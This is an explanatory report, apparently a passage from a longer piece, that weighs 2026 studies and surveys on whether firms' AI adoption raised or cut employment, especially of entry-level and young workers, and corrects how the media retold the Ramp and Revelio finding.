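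That last omission could connect his result with growing headcount. A company that once paid freelancers to write marketing copy might buy an AI subscription and hire one employee to run it. Stevens would record less freelance work and more AI, while Revelio would record one more employee. Bringing work in-house this way would add to headcount at adopting firms even if total paid human work fell. Neither study measures how often this happened, but it is unlikely to account for much of the 10.2%, because freelancers took so little of firms' spending to begin with.

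### Growth at AI users before generative AI

Research done before chatbots mostly found growth at firms that used AI. Babina and colleagues, whose results on junior staff appear above, also found that sales and employment grew faster at companies that hired more people with AI skills. Hampole, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2025) point out in *Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market* that these firms did not show measurable gains in productivity or signs of automation.

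Hampole and her co-authors looked for both effects at once, in data from 2010 to 2023. They used résumés from Revelio Labs to find the employees who built AI systems at each firm, then used a language model to extract what those systems did. One JPMorgan Chase employee, for instance, described working on models that forecast credit risk and fraud. The researchers compared such descriptions with the O\*NET task lists to see which occupation's work each system resembled, and these models matched the work of credit analysts. According to their slides, the AI use they inferred for each sector and firm size had a correlation of about 0.9 with what firms reported to the Census Bureau.

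To deal with selection, they predicted each firm's AI hiring from the universities where it had traditionally recruited. If one bank hires mostly from a university that starts producing many AI graduates and its rival hires from one that doesn't, AI becomes cheaper for the first bank for reasons unrelated to its growth plans. This method supports causal claims much better than the timing of a firm's own purchases does. It could still fail if those universities also began producing more graduates in other fields who help firms grow.

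Estimates from this method show that AI use raised revenue, profits and employment. Murray, in *How artificial intelligence impacts the US labor market*, estimates that a large increase in AI use raised employment by about 6% and sales by 9.5% over five years. The employment gain at Ramp's heavy spenders passed 6% within about six months, which is another reason to doubt that AI caused all of it.

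The corrected estimates were about 30% larger than the simple ones. Hampole and colleagues explain that the adopters in their data were large, profitable companies, which usually grow more slowly than small ones, so a simple comparison understated the effect of AI. Ramp's heavy spenders are small and were growing quickly before they adopted AI, so the same kind of correction could well lower the estimate for them.

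AI did replace labour inside the growing firms. When an occupation's average exposure to its employer's AI systems was one standard deviation higher, its share of the firm's staff fell by about 14.5% over five years. But its share rose by about 7.5% when that exposure was one standard deviation more concentrated in a few tasks. An accountant can do other work while an AI system files expense reports, but a service agent has little else to do if a chatbot can handle most customer enquiries. These effects nearly cancelled out across the economy. The highly paid jobs most exposed to AI even slightly increased their share of total employment, because the firms that employed such people grew faster.

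Some members of the same team have since linked a Census survey of AI use to tax records. In *Labor, Despite AI*, Chequer, Herkenhoff and colleagues (2026) found that after firms adopted AI in 2021 or 2022, pay grew an average of 2% to 3% more for the most exposed workers than for others at the same firm. At firms that said AI had reduced their workforce, this difference was about six to seven percentage points lower, so exposed workers' pay fell relative to that of their coworkers.

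Nearly all of this evidence concerns systems that companies built for particular purposes, such as detecting fraud or forecasting demand. Lawrence Schmidt, who worked on both studies, told Murray that generative AI could take on a wider range of tasks because it can learn from fewer examples. People would then have fewer tasks to move to. In his team's model, this would make exposure less concentrated and weaken the effect that protected many exposed jobs before 2023. He also thought generative AI might make everyone more productive, and called the balance between these two effects "the million-dollar question".

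## Studies of young workers and occupations exposed to AI

The best-known evidence that AI is reducing young people's employment comes from the Stanford payroll study, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*. The study compares occupations by their AI exposure scores and has no data on which firms use AI. For the November 2025 version, Brynjolfsson and colleagues had ADP records on 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers a month, including 250,000 to 350,000 aged 22 to 25. The Current Population Survey (CPS), the household survey behind the official unemployment rate, covers only about 44,000 to 51,000 employed people of all ages, too few to follow young workers in particular occupations.

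The team sorted occupations into five groups by their exposure to AI, mainly using scores from Eloundou and colleagues. From late 2022 to September 2025, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations fell 6%, while employment of older workers in those occupations rose 6% to 9%.

The 16% figure that made the study famous comes from a comparison inside firms. Suppose a company has 100 young people in the most exposed jobs and 100 in the least exposed. If a bad year leads it to cut both groups to 90, the statistical model attributes the whole fall to the company. If it cuts the exposed group to 84 and keeps the other at 100, the model records a 16% relative fall. This removes the effect of a lost contract or higher interest rates, as long as they affect all of a firm's young staff alike. (The body of the paper gives the estimate as 15 log points, which is a fall of about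 14%.)

### The 2026 update

In August 2026, Brynjolfsson and colleagues extended the data to June 2026 and replaced the earlier 16% estimate with a simpler measure. Since November 2022, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds had fallen about 11% in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grown about 10% in the other three. Their employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had grown at the same rate as in the others. This gap had been 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers had no comparable gap, and total employment in the most exposed fifth grew by 4%, compared with 6% for the whole sample.

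The 19% makes no adjustment for what happened at particular firms. The estimates that do make one have become weaker for the most exposed jobs:

| Within-firm estimate for ages 22–25, in log points | Most exposed fifth | Second most exposed fifth |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 version | −11.7 | −10.5 |
| Data to June 2026, same sample rules | −5.3 (not significant) | −12.8 |
| Data to June 2026, looser sample rules | −6.8 | −11.3 |

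The team had improved its matching of job titles to occupations and filled in missing titles from workers' own histories, and these estimates were the most sensitive to the changes. The within-firm estimate, previously 16%, has roughly halved as a result, while the raw gap has grown. Part of the raw gap therefore probably reflects which firms employ young people in exposed jobs.

Employment of young workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell about 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth, but only about 9 points after an adjustment for the share of graduates in each occupation. The adjustment is needed if graduates had a bad few years for reasons other than AI, but it removes part of AI's effect if AI is good at exactly what universities teach.

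The gap is also much larger in ADP's payroll records than in the American Community Survey, a large government survey. Between 2022 and 2024 it was about 13 points in ADP's records and 2 points, indistinguishable from zero, in the survey. But in professional services, information and finance the two sources nearly agree, at 23 and 21 points. The Stanford result is therefore strongest in the industries that include most of Ramp's heavy spenders.

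Two details make AI a more plausible cause. Employers hired fewer young people into exposed jobs but did not lose them faster, which is probably how a firm would adjust if it expected to need fewer juniors. Young employment also fell most in jobs where people mostly use Claude to do tasks for them, and did not fall in the same way where they use it to learn or to check their own work. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) still call the results "descriptive patterns, not causal estimates" in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, their summary of the update.

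### Did the decline begin before AI?

The main objection is that junior hiring began to fall about six months before ChatGPT's release, according to the Harvard economist David Deming in OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026). He suspects remote work is the cause, and the New York Fed has found that companies are less likely to hire recent graduates into jobs that people can do remotely.

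Employ America's *Don't blame AI for the rise in recent graduate unemployment* makes a similar case with employment rates. Recent graduates' lead over all workers peaked at 12.1 percentage points in the summer of 2021. It shrank by 0.6 points before ChatGPT came out and by another point in the following year, so the decline began before ChatGPT but was about twice as fast afterwards.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues accept that the trends differed before ChatGPT. Exposed occupations did unusually well in the pandemic, when office workers could work from home. Employment of young workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations, relative to the least exposed fifth, rose about 13 points above its 2018–19 level by mid-2020. It had returned to that level by November 2022 and has since fallen about 17 points below it. They argue that if the fall were only a reversal of the pandemic boom, it should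 have stopped at the old level.

This answers one version of the objection well, but the same figures also lend the critics some support. The gap closed by 13 points in the roughly 28 months before ChatGPT, about 0.45 points a month, then opened by 17 points in the following 43 months, about 0.40 points a month. On average, the decline was no faster after ChatGPT than before it, even though AI use spread enormously. A slower change that began around 2020 could explain the decline in both periods, and the researchers name remote work and disrupted schooling as plausible contributors.

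The Stanford team tested remote work directly, and adjusting for it only reduced the 18-point gap to about 15 points. However, Lambert and Schindler had found in Revelio's profiles that AI exposure no longer predicted a fall in the junior share of new hires once they accounted for remote work. When the Stanford team ran the same analysis on ADP's records, remote work mattered less and AI exposure mattered more. The two datasets cover different people, and the Stanford team identified juniors by age while Lambert and Schindler used Revelio's seniority levels. Either difference could explain the conflicting results. The Stanford and Ramp studies differ in the same ways, so comparing them also calls for caution.

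### The Harvard study

The use of age or payroll records can't explain every disagreement between the studies. In *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025) used Revelio's profiles and, like Kharazian and colleagues, counted the bottom two of its seven seniority levels as junior. But they found that junior employment fell at firms that adopted AI.

The first version of their paper covered 284,974 US firms, and the May 2026 revision covers 281,111. To find adopters, the pair searched 198.8 million job advertisements for terms such as "ChatGPT" and "prompt engineering" and found 603,152 matches. They then used a language model to pick out 131,845 advertisements for "GenAI integrators", people who would build generative AI into the firm's work or run it there. A firm counts as an adopter if it posted at least one such advertisement by March 2025.

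As a check, the researchers looked at how employees described their own jobs. By late 2024, mentions of generative AI had risen by about 3.5 percentage points at adopters and 0.7 points at other firms, so the advertisements seem to identify firms where work changed.

| | Ramp and Revelio Labs | Harvard |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence of adoption | Three months of payments to AI vendors | An advertisement for an AI integrator |
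| Adopters | 1,664 high-intensity, 3,969 low-intensity | 10,433 |
| Average staff | 27 at high-intensity, 193 at low-intensity | 546 |
| Comparison group | Later adopters in the same intensity group | Firms without such an advertisement |
| Entry-level headcount | +12.0% at high-intensity, −1.7% at low-intensity | −8% |
| When measured | Average over 24 months | Eight quarters after adoption |

The −8% comes from the Callaway–Sant'Anna estimator, which the Ramp study also uses. Junior employment at adopters does not differ significantly from that at other firms in the eight quarters before the first advertisement, and starts to fall about two quarters after it. Senior employment does not fall. In a simpler comparison that ignores when each firm adopted, junior employment drops about 9% in the six quarters from the start of 2023. Hosseini and Lichtinger estimated that drop at 7.7% in the first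 version of their paper.

Timing is a problem for the simpler comparison because roughly 95% of the eventual adopters had not yet posted their first integrator advertisement when their junior employment began to fall. Only about 30 firms a month posted their first one before 2023. Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest that firms stopped hiring juniors because they expected AI to do the work soon. That could be true, but large technology companies were also cutting back at the time after a hiring boom. The researchers still found a fall of about 9% when they compared juniors with seniors in the same firm and allowed each industry its own trend for both groups. However, a slump specific to juniors at the kind of firm that later hired AI integrators could still produce this result. The estimate dated from each firm's own advertisement is better evidence, though its last quarter uses data only from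 firms that had advertised by early 2023.

Slower hiring accounts for the 8% or 9% fall in the number of juniors. Adopters hired about four fewer juniors a quarter than they otherwise would have, which the revised paper describes as an 80% reduction. That percentage looks wrong because it is based on 5.06 hires, apparently the average for all firms, whereas adopters had been hiring 17.45 juniors a quarter, according to the first version. Against that rate, four fewer hires is a cut of about 23%, which is also more consistent with the fall in the number of juniors.

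In a sample of job advertisements from 1,000 firms, tasks that AI could speed up became rarer in AI adopters' junior job descriptions after ChatGPT's release, but not in their senior ones. The junior result is only marginally significant.

### Why the same workforce data can give opposite results

A 27-person software company that buys coding agents on a card would count as a high-intensity adopter in the Ramp study. In the Harvard study, it would count as a non-adopter unless it advertised for someone to run the tools. It might not be in the Harvard data at all, because Hosseini and Lichtinger required at least 20 new positions between January 2021 and March 2025. Chandar made the more general point in 2025 that job advertisements probably miss a good deal of AI use.

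A typical Harvard adopter would be an insurer with 550 staff that hires an engineer to automate its claims letters. If it paid for AI through Ramp, it would have to spend more than $18,000 a month to reach the high-intensity average of $33.67 per employee, so it would more likely be a low-intensity adopter. The Harvard adopters therefore look more like Ramp's low-intensity adopters than its high-intensity ones, and the mix of staff at the low-intensity adopters also shifted away from juniors, though much less.

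The two ways of dating adoption may also pick out different points in a firm's growth. Ramp's heavy spenders may have bought AI at the start of a planned expansion, whereas a company advertising for AI specialists may be near the end of a hiring spree, after which hiring would slow even without AI. The flat trend before adoption in the Harvard study is evidence against a large bias of this kind, but neither study rules it out.

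According to Hosseini and Lichtinger, Simon, who co-wrote the Ramp study, reported in 2025 that entry-level job advertisements in Revelio's data had fallen more than 35% since January 2023, with the steepest drops in roles exposed to AI. This earlier finding doesn't contradict the Ramp study, because it concerns advertisements across the market, while the Ramp study covers staff at a small group of firms.

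### Unemployment among graduates in 2026

If AI were closing off first jobs on a large scale, the class of 2026 should have struggled to find work. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, checked this using CPS data from June, July and August on people aged 22 to 25 who had a bachelor's degree and were no longer studying. Unemployment in this group is nearly two percentage points higher in summer than in the rest of the year, so they compared 2026 with earlier summers instead of with the spring.

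They found no spike in unemployment among young graduates, and no significant rise relative to older graduates or young people without degrees. Including graduates who wanted a job but were not actively looking, whom the official rate leaves out, added nearly two percentage points to the unemployment rate, but there was still no significant increase in 2026. Across occupations, they found some evidence that unemployment was related to how easily people could do the work remotely, as Deming would expect.

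This is good evidence against a sudden collapse, but weaker evidence against the slow decline in the Stanford data. A graduate who wanted to be a programmer but works in a café counts as employed. Fairlie and Wu also compared 2026 with the previous four years, so any decline that had already built up by 2025 would be part of their baseline. And the CPS sample of recent graduates is small, so a modest rise in unemployment could go undetected.

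Graduate unemployment was high before the summer. SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, puts it at 5.6% in early 2026 and thinks AI may be part of the reason. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* casts more doubt on AI's role, because unemployment has also risen over the past three years for young people without degrees, who are less likely to work in exposed jobs. This is evidence against AI as the main cause, but it isn't decisive, because the Stanford team also found a gap between more and less exposed jobs in occupations with few graduates, such as clerical work, and because graduates who can't find office jobs may take jobs that non-graduates would have had.

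Other work from 2026 is similarly split. *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears* (Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues, 2026) found no statistically significant change in job advertisements or layoffs in exposed occupations, although the average worker surveyed saw a 20% chance of losing their job to AI within two years. This result covers workers of all ages, and the Stanford team found no broad displacement either. But a Census Bureau paper by Tucker found a pattern by age and industry in government records that broadly matches the Stanford one. In Sweden, Lodefalk and co-authors found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in highly exposed jobs had fallen about 5.5% relative to less exposed jobs at the same employers, close to the latest American within-firm estimate for the most exposed fifth.

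### Which findings conflict with the 12% entry-level gain

The Stanford result and the 12% gain at heavy spenders can both be right, even at a single company. Suppose a firm has 100 juniors in exposed jobs and 100 in other jobs, and these grow to 102 and 122. Entry-level headcount rises from 200 to 224, or 12%, but the exposed jobs fall 16% relative to the others, because 102 divided by 122 is 0.84. A within-firm comparison like the one behind the Stanford 16% removes the firm's overall growth, which the Ramp study measures.

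That example shows only that the numbers are compatible. The Ramp study's estimates by role show no clear sign of such a shift at heavy spenders.

The two results are easier to reconcile because entry-level workers are not necessarily young. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the ADP sample, while entry-level jobs make up 42% of staff at the average Ramp adopter. If the age mix is similar at Ramp adopters, people in their early twenties hold at most about a quarter of those jobs. A firm could raise its entry-level headcount by 12% without hiring any recent graduates. The Stanford finding therefore casts more doubt on Kharazian's belief that AI-heavy firms are seeking out young people than on his estimate.

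Employment can also grow at small adopters while it falls elsewhere, and ADP's records would largely miss that growth because they under-represent small firms. Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge that some exposed entry-level work may have moved to new, smaller businesses. But Ramp's heavy spenders employ far too few people to offset the decline. They had about 16,500 entry-level workers, so a 12% gain is about 2,000 jobs. The Harvard adopters had very roughly 2.4 million junior staff, so a 9% decline is more than 200,000 jobs. Other small firms like Ramp's heavy spenders certainly exist, but it would take around a hundred times as many to offset that loss.

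The Harvard result is the one that conflicts with the 12%, if both are read as the effect of adopting AI on firms in general. The two studies use the same seniority levels, staff data supplier and estimator, but their estimates for junior employment have opposite signs. The findings are compatible only if the effect depends on the kind of firm, or if one or both reflect something other than AI. The Danish fall in hiring, which was sharpest among young graduates, is even harder to explain by firm size because it occurred at small firms.

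Differences between US states also make the 12% a poor guide to AI users as a whole. The Stanford team grouped states by how much their workers use Claude. Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations fell about 19% in the states with the most use, and fell least in the states with the least use. One would expect the opposite pattern if adopting AI usually led firms to hire more young people, though the states with the most use may simply have more technology companies that were cutting back.

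Kharazian and colleagues could test much of this because Revelio holds both the job advertisements and the staff profiles. They could apply the Harvard definition of adoption to Ramp's customers and see whether changing only the definition changes the result for junior employment. They could also repeat the Harvard analysis for adopters with fewer than 50 staff. If junior employment rose at those firms too, firm size would explain most of the disagreement.

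## What companies say AI has done to their staffing

In late 2025 and 2026, central banks and the US Census Bureau asked many thousands of firms whether AI had changed how many staff they employ. About nine in ten or more said it had not.

### Small effects so far, larger ones expected

Yotzov and colleagues asked nearly 6,000 executives how AI had affected the number of employees in their business over the past three years, and what effect they expected over the next three. The executives chose from five answers, ranging from a fall of more than 5% to a rise of more than 5%. To calculate averages, the researchers counted changes of more than 5% as 7.5% and smaller changes as 2.5%.

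| Country | No effect in past three years | Average effect, past three years | Average expected effect, next three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 89% | −0.09% | −1.2% |
| United Kingdom | 89% | −0.14% | −1.4% |
| Germany | 95% | +0.07% | Smaller fall |
| Australia | 81% | +0.32% | Roughly balanced |
| All four | Over 90% | About zero | −0.7% |

The expected 0.7% fall in employment would mean about 1.75 million fewer jobs across the four countries by 2028. Most firms (63%) expected no effect, while 26% expected a fall and about 11% a rise. British firms raised their expected fall from 0.8% to 1.4% during 2025. Those that expected a cut thought about two thirds of it would come from hiring fewer people, which is also how the Danish adopters fell below their earlier trend.

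In October 2026 the team released a revised version. Orrell (2026) writes in *THE DAILY SCRAPE*, a newsletter on AI and work, that executives still reported almost no net effect on employment, but more than 40% now expected gains or losses. The team had planned to add more countries, so a different mix of firms may explain some of the increase.

The Census Bureau asked AI-using businesses about a shorter period, the previous six months. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) compares two rounds of the survey. In the winter of 2023–24, 2.8% said AI had increased their total employment and 2.6% said AI had reduced it. Two years later the figures were 2.3% and 2.0%, and the other 95.7% reported no change. According to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, about 117,000 businesses responded in the later round, around 10% of those asked.

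Ten percent of firms using AI reported that it performed a task an employee used to do, five times the share that reported a fall in employment. Among firms where AI had taken over tasks, the share reporting that it had taken over "a large number" rose from 2.4% to 7.1% in two years. Firms can evidently hand work to AI without cutting jobs, at least at first.

Just over 1% of the AI users in the Census survey had hired anyone with AI skills in order to use the technology. This fits poorly with Kharazian's belief that employers that use AI heavily are looking for people who already know the tools, although most firms in the survey are probably not heavy users.

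Finance executives gave similar answers, though these varied by company size. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues surveyed 734 of them near the end of 2025 for *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (2026). Companies with at least 500 employees expected AI to reduce their employment by 0.7% in 2026, while smaller companies expected it to rise by 0.08%. Weighted to represent the whole economy, the answers imply about 500,000 fewer jobs, with a 95% confidence interval from 262,000 to 741,000.

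The rise at smaller companies is in the same direction as the Ramp and Revelio result but much smaller. The median small company in the survey expected to spend $357 per employee on AI in 2026, or about $30 a month, close to the $33.67 average for Ramp's heavy spenders. The comparison is rough because the $357 also covers training and hardware. But even if only one small company in ten spent that much and grew 10% because of it, the average rise across small companies would be about 1%, more than ten times what their executives expected.

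Firms in regional surveys also expect modest effects. Nearly half of the firms in a St. Louis Fed survey in May 2026 expected no noticeable effect on staffing over the next year, according to TechInformed's *Is AI actually replacing workers, or just changing what they do?* Barrero and colleagues found in March that US executives expected AI to reduce their demand for graduates by 0.8% and for non-graduates by 1.1% over the next 12 months. The difference is small but in the same direction as the shift towards more educated staff at Ramp's light spenders.

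### What executives can and cannot know

Surveys can pick up AI use that costs nothing. Lebastard and Sondermann (2026) reported in *Artificial Intelligence* that, in a European Central Bank (ECB) survey of about 5,000 firms, two thirds said their employees used AI but only a quarter invested in it. Payment records would miss many of the firms that use AI without investing in it. Surveys also let firms explain why they use AI and what they plan to do next, which payment records don't show.

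An executive who reports AI's effect on staffing has to guess how many people the firm would have employed without it. Suppose a firm of 50 uses AI to develop a new product, then hires five people to sell it. The owner may credit the product and answer that AI had no effect. Another owner might stop replacing clerks who leave and attribute that to weak sales. Both firms would count as "no change", even though AI changed their staffing. Danish adopters that grew more slowly than before could easily have given the same answer, because their payrolls were still rising.

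Small staffing changes are also easy to overlook. The average gain at Ramp's heavy spenders was about 2.7 people per firm, and the Census question covers only six months.

Yotzov and colleagues defend their respondents by citing the accuracy of the respondents' past forecasts, which is decent but not as good as the researchers suggest. In one of their panels, a firm that expected its employment to grow 10 percentage points faster than another's saw it grow only about 4.7 points faster on average. Those forecasts were also of total employment, which researchers can check a year later, but nobody can check what a firm's employment would have been without AI.

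Executives may also have reasons to slant their answers. Blaming AI for a layoff can sound better to investors than admitting to poor sales, while a manager who has replaced people with software may prefer not to mention it. These motives are probably weaker in a confidential survey than in a public announcement. But people's views of AI still depend on their position. About 3,000 US employees who were asked the same questions expected AI to raise employment at their firms by 0.5% over three years, whereas US executives expected a fall of 1.2%. Both groups were describing American firms, so at least one is probably wrong.

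Even accurate answers would not show AI's effect on the whole economy. Barrero and colleagues think their estimates lean pessimistic, because existing firms can't report jobs at companies that don't exist yet, or jobs that arise when higher productivity gives people more to spend.

### Gusto's two studies of small businesses

Payroll records let researchers measure employment without relying on executives' guesses. Gusto, which has more than 400,000 small-business customers, published two such studies in 2026. Only the second is a study of firms that use AI, although people often describe both that way.

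The first, Gusto's *The Reality of AI’s Impact on Small Businesses*, followed about 7,700 firms from January 2023 to November 2025. It scored how exposed each firm's jobs were to AI, using the method of Eloundou and colleagues. When a firm's average score rose by 10 percentage points, its monthly revenue was about 2.2% higher six months later. Headcount was about 1.7% higher, according to Crumley (2026), *This Study Says AI Isn’t Killing Jobs*. Gusto had no data on whether the firms used AI, although Crumley described those whose scores rose as having increased their use of it.

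A firm's exposure score can rise because of whom it hires. If a repair business with five workers whose average score is 20% hires a bookkeeper with a score of 80%, the average rises to 30%. Businesses often add office staff when they are expanding, so the firm could well have higher revenue and more hiring six months later even if nobody there used a chatbot. The study is therefore weak evidence about AI adoption. Its results by age are more useful. Employment of workers aged 22 to 28 in highly exposed jobs fell while that of older workers rose, much as in the Stanford payroll study.

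The second study, Gusto's *Small Businesses that Adopted AI Are Hiring Faster* (2026), linked payroll records to an April 2025 survey. It compared 1,593 businesses that used AI with 669 that knew about AI but had not adopted it, using the same Callaway–Sant'Anna estimator as Kharazian and colleagues. After four quarters, headcount was about 7% higher at the adopters than at comparable firms. The gain was about 10% at businesses with fewer than 10 employees, but there was no gain at the larger businesses mentioned earlier.

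This gives some independent support to the idea that very small firms grow after they adopt AI. Gusto's headcounts are better than Revelio's because they come from payroll, but its adoption dates are less precise because businesses reported only the year they first used AI. Some of the growth it counted as following adoption may therefore have come before it. The gap was already about 4.5% early in the first year, whereas Ramp's heavy spenders were 2.0% ahead after three months.

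### Do heavy users answer differently?

Many companies report that AI has not changed their staffing, which is consistent with the lack of detectable employment growth at the Ramp customers that spend lightly on AI. Most firms are probably more like these light spenders than the heavy spenders. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a review by Federal Reserve staff, concludes that most firms still use AI only lightly or not at all.

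A survey weighted by employment could also miss growth at heavy spenders almost completely, because they employed only 1.8% of workers in the Ramp sample. If every heavy spender had told Yotzov and colleagues that AI had raised its employment by more than 5%, the average effect would have risen by only about 0.14 percentage points.

The Census answers are harder to reconcile with a large effect, because Tabarrok's figures count each firm equally. Suppose one AI user in ten is a heavy spender, and half of those firms say AI increased their staff over the previous six months. Then 5% of all AI users would report an increase, but only 2.3% did. Owners may not connect their hiring with AI, or AI may have caused less of the growth at Ramp's heavy spenders than the 10.2% suggests.

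A few survey analyses separate heavy AI users from light ones. *Adopting and investing in AI* (Ferrando, Lamboglia and colleagues, 2026) uses the same ECB survey as Lebastard and Sondermann but looks at firms' expectations for the following year.

| Source | What counts as heavy use | Result for heavy users |
|---|---|---|
| Kharazian and colleagues | Top third by AI spend per employee | 10.2% more staff than later heavy spenders |
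| Lebastard and Sondermann | Firm reports significant use | About 4% more likely to add staff |
| Ferrando and colleagues | Firm reports significant use | Expect 1.3 points more employment growth than non-users |
| *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* | AI in more business functions, more operational investment | More likely to report a fall in employment |
| Gusto | AI built deep into operations | Same gain as everyday users |

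Lebastard and Sondermann's result is the closest match to the Ramp pattern. They found no significant difference in hiring between AI users overall and other firms, but firms that made significant use of AI were 4% more likely to be adding staff, and small firms accounted for the effect. That figure is a difference in the chance that a firm added anyone, so it can't confirm a 10% gain in headcount.

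Their method also deals with two of the problems above. Firms reported their AI use and their employment separately, so no executive had to guess at AI's effect. The comparison also adjusts for changes in each firm's sales, profits, investment and outlook, which makes it harder to argue that heavy users were hiring only because business was good. But if AI increases a firm's sales and the firm hires more people as a result, the adjustment removes that effect too. And since the method compares different firms in the same quarter, it can't show whether the AI use or the hiring came first.

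The extra hiring came from firms that said they used AI for research and innovation, while those that used it to cut labour costs hired less and laid off more. Only 15% of AI users named labour costs as a reason. Ramp's data would not distinguish the two kinds of firm, because their invoices would look the same. If Ramp's heavy spenders were mostly small companies that wanted to build new products, that could explain why they grew, and why the result might not hold for a large insurer that buys AI to process claims with fewer people.

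Baslandze and colleagues found something similar for productivity. Companies that mainly aimed to improve products or reach more customers expected bigger gains in revenue per employee than other companies, while aiming to cut labour costs made no clear difference. This supports Kharazian's suggestion that AI lets small firms do more, though higher revenue per employee doesn't necessarily lead to hiring.

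Significant AI users' growth plans also partly reflect what kind of firms they are. In the data that Ferrando and colleagues used, significant users expected employment to grow 2.8% over the next 12 months, and non-users expected 0.6%. Adjusting for size, sector and country reduced the gap from 2.2 percentage points to 1.3. Young firms were twice as likely as others to be significant users, and such firms often plan to grow whether or not they use AI.

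In the Census analysis, by contrast, firms that used AI in more business functions, or had invested more in their operations to use it, were more likely to report that it had reduced their employment. This may be partly because a firm with many uses of AI has more chances to notice any effect, including an increase. But once the researchers accounted for these broader uses and investments, employees' own use of AI for tasks such as writing had no significant link to job cuts. At $33.67 per employee, many of Ramp's heavy spenders may have been buying tools for individual employees rather than rebuilding their operations around AI. If so, the two findings don't directly conflict, though neither dataset can show whether this was the case.

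Gusto found that businesses using AI for everyday tasks grew as much as those that had built it deep into their operations, while growth differed clearly by business size. This also raises doubt about whether heavy use matters at all. It makes it more likely that size, not only spending, helps explain the gap between Ramp's heavy and light spenders.

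## How the finding was used in the jobs debate of 2026

The announcement made the result easy to misread. The short description of Kharazian's 30 June post, which search engines and social media sites can show under its title, reads "firms that adopt AI grow employment by 10%" and doesn't mention heavy spending. The post itself limited the gain to high-intensity adopters.

Some headlines still overstated the finding. On the day of the release, Wood (2026) wrote in *AI Isn't Killing Jobs* that the companies using AI most were "Leading a Hiring Boom", though the estimated gain is fewer than three people per firm. TechRepublic made a causal claim in the headline of *Data From 21,000 Firms Reveals*, stating that AI spending "Is Creating Jobs, Not Killing Them". It also listed finance among the functions where heavy spenders were hiring more, but the study's estimate for finance staff (+4.6%)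 is not statistically significant.

Other reporters were more careful. Big Technology wrote that heavy adoption was "linked to" more hiring, and pointed out that the firms spent little and that many were start-ups. Hale (2026) had a broad headline, *New report claims companies which embrace AI also add more workers (eventually)*, but limited the result to high-intensity adopters in the summary. The best news account was Herrera's in Fortune in August, which reported that the bottom two thirds of adopters had not grown, and that the heaviest spenders were smaller companies that might have been growing regardless of AI.

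### Errors in the retelling

Christopher (2026) covered the study for the Los Angeles Times in *Research Suggests Jobs May be Safer at Companies that Embrace AI*, and PYMNTS summarised it for the payments industry in *AI Adoption Fuels Hiring, Not Layoffs, New Data Shows*. NetChoice's *The Companies Betting Biggest on AI Are Hiring the Most* used it to argue against regulation, and SIEPR cited it in the policy brief *What is really happening to jobs?* Each of these four pieces contains at least one claim that the study does not support.

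| Account | Claim | Result in the study |
|---|---|---|
| Christopher | Heavy spenders paid more than $100 per employee a month | $33.67 on average |
| Christopher | Light spenders cut staff | No detectable change (−0.6%) |
| PYMNTS | Heavy spenders were already larger | 27 people on average, compared with 104 at never-adopters |
| PYMNTS | The study covered only white-collar workers | It covered all staff, including those at restaurants and farms |
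| NetChoice | Young workers became a larger share of staff | Entry-level workers of any age did |
| NetChoice | Light spenders looked no different from never-adopters | They looked no different from later light spenders, but grew 6.5% relative to never-adopters |
| SIEPR | Employment grew 10% "among firms adopting AI" | Only the top third grew, and the average for all adopters is about 2.5% |

The mistaken figure of $100 per employee probably comes from the study's adoption rule, which requires a firm to spend at least $100 a month in total. The owner of a company with 27 employees could think they had to spend more than $2,700 a month to resemble the firms that grew, when those firms averaged about $900.

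PYMNTS may have applied the abstract's description of adopters in general to the heavy spenders. The error makes a result about very small companies sound like one about big ones. PYMNTS credited the white-collar claim to Dunham and became the second trade publication to print Dunham's mistake.

Erika McEntarfer, who ran the Bureau of Labor Statistics until August 2025, and two co-authors cite the study twice in SIEPR's brief. They first explain that the firms with the highest AI spending per head drove the effect, but later they omit this and list the 10% growth among several signs that AI adoption has had "little effect on employment". A 10% rise would be a large effect, so the average for all adopters, which is not statistically significant, would have supported their point much better.

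Kharazian himself sometimes described the finding too broadly. When Christopher asked how the result fitted with the Stanford payroll study, he replied that hiring was strong "at the firms that use AI, and the firms that use AI intensely". The study supports that claim only for the firms that use AI intensely. By October, the update he had promised had not appeared on Ramp's page for the paper.

### Investors and lobbyists

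According to PYMNTS, Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, argued in April that when legal, consulting and financial services get cheaper, people buy so much more of them that employment rises. He called this the "Jevons employment effect", after the economist William Stanley Jevons, who observed in 1865 that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's use of coal. In the terms used earlier, his argument is that demand is elastic enough for the scale effect to outweigh substitution. On 12 July, Apollo (2026) presented the Ramp and Revelio study as more evidence for the idea.

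The study can't test this theory because it has no data on prices or sales. Its results are also weak in the sectors Slok named, with no significant growth at heavy spenders in finance or in professional services, which include law and consulting.

PYMNTS cited PwC's 2026 Global AI Jobs Barometer as further support. It found that the companies most exposed to AI had grown 52% since 2018, compared with 36% for the least exposed. But companies exposed to AI have not necessarily adopted it, and four of those years came before ChatGPT's release.

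NetChoice, a trade association of internet companies, used the study to argue against state laws on AI. It objects to proposals to require special notices of AI-related layoffs and to regulate management by algorithm, arguing that they would punish "the very investment that is creating the jobs". NetChoice did acknowledge that only the top tier of spenders grew and that the paper had not been peer reviewed. It also praised the researchers for not claiming more than their data supported, although the same article credits AI with helping these companies expand.

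The study has little bearing on those proposals, because growth at some companies does not make layoff notices unnecessary at companies that are cutting jobs. The existing federal law on mass layoffs generally covers employers with at least 100 workers, nearly four times as many as the average heavy spender has.

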